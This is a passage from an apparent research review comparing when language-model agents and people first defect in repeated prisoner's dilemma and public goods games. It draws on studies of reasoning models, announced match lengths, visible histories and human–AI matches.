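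Jung and colleagues found that the agents often didn't follow the human pattern of cooperating for a while and then defecting for good. Some switched back and forth, and some defected early and apparently at random. In such matches, as in people's early matches, the first defection may be a stray choice, so its timing may be weak evidence of a plan for the end. The researchers plot the first-defection rounds but tabulate only the differences between societies, so it is difficult to compare the rounds precisely with the human averages.

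They also counted words in the agents' written reasons. Without resilient cooperators, the reasoning models used 1.3 words about cooperation for each word about defection, and the instruction-tuned models used about 3. This difference, too, comes from one model, Gemma, which used more than five words about cooperation for each word about defection. Llama, which is also instruction-tuned, used about six words about defection for each word about cooperation.

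### What a one-sentence reminder changed

Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total score. They tested this on one reasoning model, Qwen3, and one instruction-tuned model, Llama.

In the 30-round matches, the gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous and extortionate programs grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. It kept cooperating with the generous programs for most of the match, but still stopped quickly with the extortionate ones. Llama hardly changed, from −12 to −10 points. (The paper's summary makes the effect on reasoning models look larger, because it compares Qwen3 after the reminder with the average of all three models before it.)

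With the reminder, Qwen3 cooperated more in the ten-round matches and first defected in a later round. The effect on Llama was weaker and less consistent. The researchers conclude that reasoning models can sustain cooperation but consider too few rounds.

This fits Qwen3's written calculation, because the reminder points to what the calculation leaves out. The original prompt had already asked for the highest total score, so Qwen3 had the right goal but pursued it badly. However, the reminder also hints that defecting may be a mistake, and Qwen3 might have followed that hint without working out the later rounds. A neutral reminder, such as a request to calculate the score for the whole match, would be a better test. The experiment also used only one model of each kind, so it cannot show that reasoning models in general respond this way.

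### Larger models, with and without reasoning

One-round calculations were much less of a problem in the models tested in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told every model to maximise its own points. A model earned 3 points for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

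In single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, which would make the two kinds more alike.

The researchers also told the models that each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The models then averaged 1.77 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 2. With these payoffs, the average score equals 1 plus the cooperation rate, so the models cooperated about 77 per cent of the time, with early rounds counting for more. By the same calculation, they cooperated about 10 per cent of the time in the single-round version.

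The same models defected when there was no later round and mostly cooperated when there probably was one. Considering only one round would have led them to defect in both cases. GPT-5.2 sorted the models' written reasons into categories. In its classification, influencing the partner's later behaviour was a common concern in the repeated games but almost absent from the games without repetition or reputation.

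Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini's score. It scored 1.772 points with reasoning and 1.771 without. This is the closest comparison of its kind, because the two versions are the same model and faced the same set of partners. However, the two versions could have made different choices and still scored the same, and there were only three runs of each pairing. The matches also had no known last round, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning would cause earlier defection through backward induction.

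The models did less well in groups of three, gaining only about a third of what full cooperation would have added in a repeated public goods game. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often defected in the first round, before any other player had defected.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a sharp difference between reasoning and other models in a public goods game. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6, and in every round the models could join a group whose members punished or rewarded each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4. Llama chose the group with punishments and rewards up to 99 per cent of the time, and o1-mini chose it 28 per cent of the time.

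Some reasoning models contributed less and less, others stayed at a fixed level, and others went up and down. In one case o1-mini contributed at first and later stopped. Its stated reason was that the others had been giving about 10 tokens and it would earn most by giving nothing, and it did not mention the end of the game. Like Qwen3's calculation, this reasoning treats the others' contributions as fixed. Such a one-round calculation can appear after several rounds of cooperation, so a late first defection does not prove that a model was taking the last round into account.

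Larger model size seems to have the opposite effect. The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of about 10,000 repeated games among more than 100 models, in which the larger models of a series defected less than the smaller ones. The correlation between how often a model defected and how often it won was below 0.5. These are overall rates, and larger models don't necessarily reason for longer. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models defect more because they understand the game better.

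Reasoning can even lead a model to cooperate out of habit. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o never defected in the first round of an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, with or without a reasoning step. The researchers then flipped the payoff table, so that the familiar labels went with different rewards. GPT-4o chose "defect" in 70 per cent of these first rounds without reasoning but in only 35 per cent with it, because its reasoning identified the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the description and followed the usual advice to cooperate. Mistral Nemo, a smaller model, defected in 10 per cent of ordinary first rounds with reasoning and in none without it.

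De Melo and colleagues used a "harmony game", in which cooperating always earns more, to check whether their models followed the payoffs. The newer models, which can reason before answering, cooperated almost every time, and the older ones did so less reliably. But the newer models behaved very differently from one another in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, so following the payoffs correctly in the harmony game doesn't determine when a model will defect.

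### When a model settles on defection

A model might immediately decide to defect and then write a justification. To test this, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, cut off the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 after each sentence. They then asked it a multiple-choice question, either about what kind of partner it was facing or about whether to cooperate, and measured the probability it gave each answer.

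The model played 250 matches against five programs, with the usual payoffs. Its prompt gave the chance of another round as 70 per cent and listed the ten most recent rounds. Every match in fact lasted 30 rounds.

The model's choice typically settled only 98 per cent of the way through its reasoning. Its view of the partner settled sooner, after 29 per cent of the text against a program that always defected and 40 per cent against one that always cooperated. Tit-for-tat was harder to recognise and took 88 per cent. Changes in the model's view of the partner predicted later changes in its choice better than changes in its choice predicted later changes in its view. By this measure, the model formed a belief about the partner before it chose.

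Reasoning pushed the model towards defection against all four of these programs:

| Partner | Chance of defecting before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% |

Defecting earns the most against the first three strategies, so the reasoning helped there. It hurt against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would earn an average of 10 points per match and constant defection 7.3, given a 70 per cent chance of another round.

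Cooperation broke down because of what the model believed about its partner, a tit-for-tat program. In 95 per cent of the rounds that it ended with the wrong idea about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in the same reasoning. As the match went on, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects, and its chance of defecting rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model must have done so. It then took the partner's retaliation for hostility.

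Some of this suspicion never appeared in the written text. The researchers detected it with a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity is leading towards. In round 17 of one match against tit-for-tat, the technique detected words related to "exploit" 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote one. In about 74 per cent of rounds across all the matches, it detected words about exploitation but the model wrote none. The technique doesn't show that this suspicion caused the defection.

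In one match against the program that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected from round 8 onward. In a ten-round match of known length, the same choices would look like a human threshold strategy, but this match had no known last round. In matches like this one, the model typically switched to defection after inferring that its partner would cooperate regardless. Testing models only against a partner that always cooperates could therefore lead researchers to mistake exploitation for endgame reasoning.

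The study covers one fairly small model and fixed partners, and larger models may be better at recognising tit-for-tat.

### Reasoning from the last round

Models that were not trained to reason at length provide clear examples of endgame reasoning. In Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, four instruction-tuned models played a three-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt included the number of rounds remaining and an instruction to reason step by step. In round 3, Mixtral 8x22B wrote that its partner had cooperated twice and would probably do so again. It then defected because the partner would have no later round in which to respond.

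Unlike Qwen3, Mixtral first checked that no rounds followed, which makes its one-round comparison valid. It also predicted that its partner would cooperate, so its reasoning did not rest on distrust. Qwen 2.5 72B's output included a similar reason for contributing nothing in round 10 of a ten-round public goods game, and Madmoun and Lahlou found that such final-round collapses were common.

The researchers describe Mixtral's reasoning as a sophisticated understanding of backward induction, but it includes only the first step. The second step would have been to defect in round 2 in anticipation of a defection in round 3. The Gemini 3 models in Affonso's study also seem to have stopped at the first step. Their reasoning often mentioned "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10.

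Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment also shows how a model can get the later steps of its reasoning from outside. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson from the results, which the players saw in their next game. One lesson from the three-round prisoner's dilemma described cooperation followed by defection in round 3, and suggested either cooperating unconditionally or defecting from round 1. After a four-player version, in which everyone had cooperated at first and defected in round 3, the lesson recommended defecting from round 1.

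In the ten-round public goods game that followed, DeepSeek V3 cited these lessons and planned "preemptive defection from Round 1" to avoid being the only cooperator. This is distrust, since the model had not yet seen its partners play the new game. It had also applied a conclusion about three rounds of play to a game with ten rounds and punishments, where players had more to gain by cooperating. Madmoun and Lahlou found this kind of pessimism in 62 per cent of the reasoning they examined from players who had received the lessons, and in less than 5 per cent from players given only neutral advice.

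People's first defections also move earlier with experience, but only about one round at a time over many matches. Here the recommended round for defecting moved from 3 to 1 after two short games, because the conclusion was written explicitly in the lessons.

Players with strategic lessons earned 154 tokens on average, compared with 212 for players who had no earlier games and 251 for those with neutral lessons. If nobody had contributed or punished anyone, each player would have kept 200. So the players with strategic lessons must have lost tokens through punishment, and their low earnings don't directly measure how early they stopped cooperating.

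## How the announced length and the visible history change defection

Language models often react to the kind of ending a prompt announces, but less reliably to the chance of another round. In one set of tournaments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in round 1 almost every time when matches were likely to end right away, and mostly cooperated when they were likely to continue. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had the same information but kept cooperating. The record of earlier rounds that a model sees can also change how it plays, even in a match with no known last round.

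A player who reasons about the future needs the announced length to judge how much a defection puts at risk, and the visible history to help predict how the partner will respond. Most experiments report only cooperation rates, but a few rates are extreme enough to show when the model first defected.

### Fixed and random lengths compared

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether people care about the length of a match or about the possibility of another round. In half of the sessions, players knew that a match would last one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a player rolled a die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the match continued. The chance of another round was 0, 50 or 75 per cent, so these matches also lasted one, two or four rounds on average.

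In the last round of a fixed-length match, people cooperated about as often as in a single-round game. They cooperated more in the first round when a die would decide the length than when the length was fixed, so they took the end into account from the start. With experience, they learned to defect in fixed-length matches and to cooperate in some random-length matches.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* applies the same design to six models from 2024 and early 2025. The prompt told each model that it was a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and would earn real money. Each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 100 and the other earned 10. The table shows how often people and models cooperated over all rounds.

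| Average length | People, fixed length | People, die | Models, fixed length | Models, die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 rounds | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 rounds | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

In the first row, the two versions are the same game, because a match with no chance of a second round lasts one round. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often in the die version. The researchers suggest that wording about the future encourages models to cooperate even when there is no second round.

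The two Claude models account for all of this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in all 32 of its single-round choices in the die version and in 12 of 32 in the fixed version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 20 in the die version and 8 in the fixed version. The other four models cooperated about 9 per cent of the time on average in both versions. In the longest matches, those four cooperated slightly less with the die (14 per cent) than with a fixed length (18 per cent), whereas people cooperated more with the die.

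The models also did not adjust when the chance of another round rose from 50 to 75 per cent. With these payoffs, a player who defects against grim trigger gains 35 points at once and loses 30 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 35/65, or about 54 per cent. That threshold lies between the experiment's two probabilities, so a player who made the calculation would have cooperated more at 75 per cent.

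People cooperated more than the models, but the human figures appear to combine two sets of payoffs, and the models played only one. Under the second set, cooperation can be worthwhile even when the chance of another round is only 50 per cent. Dal Bó found that, at that probability, both players cooperated in almost 19 per cent of rounds with the second set and in less than 3 per cent with the first. The human averages also reflect learning. In fixed-length matches, people at first cooperated more than 20 per cent of the time, close to the models' 16 to 24 per cent, and then cooperated less with experience.

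In the four-round matches, OpenAI's o1 cooperated in only 4 of 128 choices and DeepSeek R1 in only 2, so they must have defected in round 1 in at least 28 and 30 of their 32 matches, respectively. They cooperated just as rarely when a die roll gave a 75 per cent chance of another round, so these two reasoning models defected early in both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reasoned before answering, but it cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds in the four-round matches and 66 per cent in the die version.

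### Raising the chance that a match will end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance of ending over a wider range. They ran seven tournaments in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against programs such as tit-for-tat and against each other. In the prompt, they told each model the chance that the match would end after each round and asked it to get the highest total score. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next.

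These are the cooperation rates of the two newer models in the main tournaments:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In this game, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. A player who wants only points can therefore cooperate when the chance of the match ending after each round is 10 or 25 per cent, but should defect when it is 75 per cent, as Gemini did. Matches in the 75 per cent tournament lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all choices came in round 1. Even if all of Gemini's few cooperative choices came in round 1, it defected in that round in about 97 per cent of its matches. This is the clearest case of the announced chance of ending affecting when a model first defects.

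GPT-4o mini did not make this change. Its cooperation rate rose from 87 to 96 per cent when matches were short, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as the model becoming even more cooperative. The rise may simply have occurred because a player that starts by cooperating and retaliates when exploited rarely gets a chance to retaliate in very short matches. After a round of mutual cooperation, GPT-4o mini cooperated again more than 99 per cent of the time in all three tournaments.

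Gemini cooperated less overall when the game had a 25 per cent chance of ending than when it had a 10 per cent chance. After mutual cooperation, however, it cooperated again 98 per cent of the time in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, so most of the fall must have come from first rounds or from rounds after someone had defected. The lower overall rate is therefore only weak evidence that Gemini broke off cooperation sooner.

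The mix of opponents also changed from phase to phase. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase of the 75 per cent tournament, and only Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting were left at the end. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### What the models wrote about the end

The models gave a short reason for each of their 31,949 choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros took a random tenth of these and had two other language models judge whether each reason mentioned the end of the match, directly or indirectly. In the cases where the two judges agreed, Gemini mentioned it in 65 per cent of its reasons when the chance of ending was 10 per cent, 55 per cent when it was 25 per cent, and 99 per cent when it was 75 per cent. For GPT-4o mini the share fell from 58 to 43 to 30 per cent, although the last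 figure comes from only ten reasons. (The paper also gives overall figures of 94 and 76 per cent for the two companies' models, which are well above the 70 and 58 per cent that its own counts add up to.)

At 25 per cent, Gemini cooperated in 63 per cent of the choices where it mentioned the end and in 82 per cent of the others. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, cooperated slightly more often when it did mention the end. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning helped to determine the choices. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing or removing the reasoning. A partner's defection could also have affected both what a model wrote and what it chose.

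A model can mention the chance of ending without working out what it implies. In the fourth round of a match with a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini defected, citing this chance as a reason to favour short-term points. But such a match has three more rounds on average, so a defection that gains 2 points against a grim-trigger partner loses about 6 later. Gemini's partner was more forgiving than a grim-trigger player, but it had already defected twice, and those defections were a better reason for caution than the chance of ending.

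GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake. When the match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, it cooperated because this "could foster trust" if the game continued. On average only a third of a further round remained, so defecting would have lost it less than a point in later play, even against a partner who never forgave. Both models had the correct probability in the prompt but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Gemini's near-total defection at 75 per cent could therefore come from a rough rule, such as defecting when the match will probably end soon, rather than from a calculation each round.

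### The kind of ending and the current round

Backward induction depends on how many rounds are left, so a player using it must track the current round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* examines the announced length and the current round separately, in a four-player public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token in the shared pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

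One version of the prompt specified ten rounds, and the other specified an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. The largest model, the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the number of rounds was uncertain, depending on the randomness setting. Smaller models and base models contributed about the same in both versions.

The large model showed no other sensitivity to the end of the game. It almost always contributed its usual amount even when the prompt announced the final round, and its contributions did not gradually decline. In the human data used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while those of the Qwen models stayed level or rose slightly.

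The paper's explanation is that the model retrieves a level of cooperation based on the type of game, higher for open-ended games than for fixed-length ones, and keeps to it without reasoning through the rounds. The model could still respond to other players. When the prompt stated how much the others would contribute, the model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each extra token from them, which is close to how people respond.

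The difference between the open and fixed versions doesn't by itself favour this explanation, because a player who reasoned about punishment would also contribute more in the open-ended game, where a later round is always possible. The expected number of rounds cannot explain the result, since the open version lasted only five rounds on average and the fixed version ten. The lack of any reaction to the final round is stronger evidence, but it has other possible explanations, such as a simple preference for contributing.

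The model was also prompted for a number but not for reasons. The clearest examples of endgame reasoning, such as Mixtral's in the three-round game, came from models instructed to reason step by step. The published example of the final-round prompt also describes a ten-round game but lists only two earlier rounds before announcing the last. If the real prompts looked like this, the contradiction may have affected the model's answers.

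Retrieval is also unlikely to explain every model's behavior. In Pal and colleagues' matches, GPT-5 defected in round 10 only when the prompt announced exactly ten rounds, so it responded to both the kind of ending and the round it had reached.

### Hidden lengths and missing answers

A model can respond to the end of a match only if it knows when the match will end. The models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* did not know that their matches would last 15 rounds, so, as the corrected version of the paper states, their cooperation to the end did not depart from backward induction.

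Dal Bó raised a related objection to experiments on people in which only the experimenter knows how long the match will last. Players form beliefs about when it will end that the experimenter can't control. A model that sees only "round 10" may likewise guess that the match is nearly over or that it will last a hundred rounds.

The correction also removed the first version's claim that Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed "strategic defection timing". The model had often used its whole limit of 1,024 tokens on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the program that ran the matches recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 choices.

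An error like this can badly distort the first-defection round. Suppose a player always means to cooperate, but the program randomly turns 78 per cent of its choices into defections. Its first recorded defection would come in round 1.3 on average, and it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through the first two rounds without one. Partners who retaliated would then defect early too.

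The error also lowered the recorded overall cooperation rate, which fell to 76 per cent later in the matches. When the researchers counted only the answers the models actually gave, the rate was about 90 per cent in rounds 11 to 15. Models that reason at length are the most likely to run out of tokens, so the same error could make reasoning look like a cause of early defection. Researchers should check the models' original answers before interpreting first defections.

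### When a longer record makes cooperation collapse

When the last round is unknown, the visible history of choices can affect defection more than any information in the prompt about when the match will end. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many earlier rounds the models could see, from none to 80. In the prompt, they put the chance of another round at 99 per cent and told the models to maximise their long-run points.

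Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The effect was much less common in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other games. Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round as long as they could see at least one earlier round. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and, to a lesser extent, Mistral 7B:

| Earlier rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | Mistral 7B, with reasoning |
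|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 85.4% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 58.9% | 95.5% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 71.4% | 94.3% |
| 80 | 20.6% | 25.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed mostly as the visible history grew from two rounds to ten. Experiments with ten-round matches usually show the whole record, so the model would see nine earlier rounds by the end. The growing history alone might therefore make it stop cooperating partway through such a match, regardless of when the match ends.

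The published scores give some idea of when the collapse happened. Liu, Li and colleagues calculated each score twice, once weighting all rounds equally and once weighting early rounds more. With 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 114 points a round with equal weighting and 134 with the early rounds weighted more, so it must have cooperated more near the start. Each figure comes from only three runs, which differed widely.

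The reported scores also don't match the stated payoffs. According to the paper, both players earned 200 points for mutual cooperation and 100 for mutual defection, and a lone defector earned 300 while the partner earned nothing. The average score should therefore always be 100 points plus one point for each percentage point of cooperation. But when GPT-OSS-20B could see no history and cooperated 47 per cent of the time, its average score was 121, not 147. The other models' scores with no visible history are also too low. These scores would fit if the two players had received a total of 200 points, not 300, when only one of them defected. If a lone defector really earned less than stated, this may be one reason so many models kept cooperating.

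### How old defections keep retaliation going

Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the defections that build up in the longer record. Models choose partly at random, so a stray defection is likely over hundreds of rounds. It soon disappears from the prompt if only two rounds are visible, but if 80 are visible it stays there for a long time, along with any retaliation that followed. As the list of defections grows, further defection becomes more likely.

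The number of earlier rounds a player can see could change the round in which it first defects. In an invented example, a player defects only when it can see two defections by its partner, and the partner defects by mistake in rounds 3 and 7 of a ten-round match. If the player can see only the previous two rounds, it never sees both mistakes at once, so it never defects and its first-defection round is recorded as 11. If it can see all earlier rounds, it first defects in round 8. The player follows the same rule in both cases, and that rule takes no account of when the match ends.

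A longer record cannot explain the first defection in a match in this way, because the record contains only cooperation until someone defects. After that, a longer record can make the other player retaliate sooner or make the retaliation last longer. This is another reason to record who defected first as well as when.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested their explanation in a trust game, another two-player game in which mutual cooperation leaves both players better off than mutual defection. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. All five models they tested cooperated much more, so the length of the text could not have been the main cause of the collapse in cooperation. But the invented rounds also made the partner look very reliable, which would lead any player who rewards cooperation to cooperate more.

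In another test, one player in a match could see two past rounds and the other could see 80. The player that could see more rounds cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

The models' written reasons suggest that a longer visible history reduced their focus on the benefits of cooperating more than it increased their suspicion. GPT-OSS-20B's use of words about cooperation fell by 57 per cent when the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. Across the models, the use of words about betrayal and risk stayed roughly the same. These are only word counts, and a model may write less about cooperation because it has already stopped cooperating.

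Written reasoning often made the collapse in cooperation worse. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in 7 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first. In the prisoner's dilemma, Mistral 7B's cooperation declined only when it reasoned first. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still collapsed when it was asked to answer directly, but only with a longer visible history. The model was trained to reason before answering, so it may have reasoned anyway.

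In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning had its largest effect on cooperation for most models when they could see no history. In that setting, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 99.9 per cent of rounds without reasoning and 2.7 per cent with it, and the other six models also cooperated less when they reasoned. Defection makes sense there, because a partner who can't see a defection can't punish it. When the models could see one earlier round, all seven cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time with reasoning. Their reasoning therefore seems to have depended partly on whether the partner could respond.

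The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term results, all taken from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 85 to 100 per cent. This resembles the effect of reminding Qwen3 about its total score. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have simply learned to cooperate, whether or not it also learned to think ahead.

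None of these matches had a known last round, so they can't show how a longer record would change behavior as the end approaches. To test this, researchers could show a model the same eight rounds of mutual cooperation each time and change only the announced length. If the model defected in round 9 of 10 but cooperated in round 9 of 20, the record could not explain the difference.

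## People playing against language-model agents

When a person and a language model play the same match, the person is usually the first to defect. In one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the model defected first in fewer than 4 per cent of matches, while people did so in 22 to 64 per cent, depending on whether the two could talk. These matches had no known last round, so they are not evidence of who would defect first as an announced end approached. Evidence is mixed on whether people defect sooner against a machine than against another person.

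In matches between people and models, both players have the same payoffs and number of rounds, which avoids a problem with most of the earlier comparisons.

### Who defects first

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 180 people at two British universities play seven matches each against GPT-5.2, and another 54 play each other. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so matches lasted five rounds on average.

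People knew whether their partner was an AI. Some of those playing an AI could not talk to it, some had a three-minute text conversation with it before each match, and others had a two-minute conversation before every round. The people who played each other also talked before every round.

| Partner and conversation | People's cooperation rate | People who defected in round 1 | Matches where the person defected first | Matches where GPT-5.2 defected first |
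|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 49% | 42% | 64% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.2, before each match | 84% | 8.5% | 22% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.2, before every round | 85% | 11% | 30% | About 1% |
| A person, before every round | 76% | 17% | – | – |

At least one player defected in about 243 of the matches without conversation, and GPT-5.2 defected first in only one of them. About two thirds of people's first defections came in round 1, before the model had done anything.

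Defecting early was a poor way to earn points. GPT-5.2 retaliated almost every time, for 2.4 rounds on average. Against a partner who keeps retaliating, a person who always defects can expect about 105 points a match, compared with 150 for steady cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperation is worth trying if there is more than a 27 per cent chance that the partner cooperates conditionally. GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 98 per cent of first rounds when there was no conversation.

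Anwar and Georgalos compare this behaviour to earlier findings that people exploit benevolent machines. Some people may instead have expected the model to defect. Mutual cooperation rose from 34 per cent of rounds in the first three matches to 52 per cent in the last three, which is consistent with people learning that they could trust the model. The researchers did not ask people what they expected, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

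A single conversation before the match reduced defection in round 1 from 42 to 8.5 per cent, and talking before every round had almost no further effect. In 98 per cent of pre-match conversations, GPT-5.2 stated a rule it would follow, most often tit-for-tat. This fits the theory that the best time to defect depends on what a player believes about the partner. The students who could talk to the model were at a different university from those who could not, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large effect.

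### What the estimated strategies leave out

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated how many people used each of six simple strategies, allowing for occasional mistakes. The table combines two of the less common strategies, both of which punish defection and can return to cooperation.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no conversation | GPT-5.2, before each match | GPT-5.2, before every round | A person, before every round |
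|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40.2% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Always cooperate | 5.6% | 13.7% | 40.1% | 14.6% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9.4% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| Grim trigger | 40.0% | 55.6% | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| Other two | 4.8% | 20.2% | 41.9% | 12.3% |

When people could talk before every round, they seem to have reciprocated with other people and cooperated unconditionally with the AI. But all the strategies except "always defect" lead to the same choices until somebody defects. In the two groups that could talk to GPT-5.2, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, so the data are weak evidence of which of these strategies people used.

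The list also has no strategy that cooperates for a while and then defects first. If a person cooperates for three rounds and then defects without provocation, the method either counts the defection as a mistake or fits the person to "always defect". The estimated error rate was highest, at 16.5 per cent, among people who could not talk to the model. Some of those errors may have been deliberate late defections.

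### With a machine or with another person

In this experiment, among people who could talk to their partner before every round, 11 per cent defected in round 1 against GPT-5.2 and 17 per cent against another person. Over all rounds, people cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with the AI, but this difference was just short of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches.

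The paper also reports a larger difference in mutual cooperation, which was 83 per cent with the AI and 69 per cent between people. Much of this gap comes from GPT-5.2's own steady cooperation, because defections in a match with the model usually come from the person, while either player may defect in a match between two people.

The comparison between human and AI partners is not perfectly controlled. The people who played each other were at the other university and had 40 seconds to talk before each round, while those who talked to the model had two minutes. No group of people played each other without talking, so it is unclear whether the 42 per cent who defected in round 1 against a silent AI would have done the same against a silent person.

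The paper's conclusion changed when its human comparison group changed. The first version, from March 2026, used data from an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, in which people who talked before every round cooperated 90 per cent of the time. The rate with GPT-5.2 was lower, at 85 per cent, and the paper concluded that people do not come to trust an AI as they trust each other. The revised version added its own human pairs, who cooperated 76 per cent of the time, less than people did with GPT-5.2.

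The two groups of human pairs differed more from each other than either did from the people playing the AI. In the older experiment, each choice also had a 10 per cent chance of registering as its opposite, which should have made cooperation harder. Differences between groups of people can therefore be larger than the effect of a machine partner, so comparing a new experiment on models with an old one on people is risky even when the payoffs match.

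### The same model under three labels

In *When Trust Collides* (2025), Jiang, Yang and colleagues kept the partner the same and changed only what people believed about it. Thirty people played three matches of 50 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They were told that one partner was a person, one a program following fixed rules, and one a language model. In fact, all three were GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructed to maximise its own score. The researchers paid people according to their points.

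People cooperated 54.0 per cent of the time with the supposed person, 47.5 per cent with the supposed program and 47.7 per cent with the acknowledged language model. In a match of 50 rounds, they cooperated with the supposed person about three more times than with either of the others. This gap came mainly from the 15 men, who cooperated 58 per cent of the time with the supposed person and 42 per cent with the supposed program. With so few people, both the overall gap and the difference between men and women could easily change in a larger experiment.

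This suggests that people cooperate less when they think they are playing a machine, but Jiang and colleagues report only averages over whole matches, so we can't tell whether people also defected sooner. They also don't mention telling people how many rounds there would be. They left the opening rounds out of two other measures, how readily people offered cooperation and how readily they returned to it, on the grounds that people were still exploring. People cooperated only about half the time, so many first defections probably happened in those rounds.

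The averages are also hard to interpret because the model could respond to what people did, so one early defection might have led to many more on both sides. Comparing only the choices in round 1 would avoid this problem, because at that point the partners differ only in their label.

Some people may also have wanted to beat the machine. When asked which of the two supposed machines they had tried harder to outscore, 63 per cent chose the language model. Someone who cares only about finishing ahead, rather than earning as many points as possible, has good reason to defect from round 1, because a player who always defects can never score less than their partner. Wanting to win could therefore lead to early defection without any reasoning about the last round.

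Researchers call people's reluctance to cooperate with machines the "machine penalty". *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people could communicate with their partners. The penalty disappeared when the models acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. This is consistent with the high cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, where GPT-5.2 usually announced that it would reward cooperation and punish defection. How people treat a machine may therefore depend on what it tells them and how it plays, which would help explain why the two experiments reached different results.

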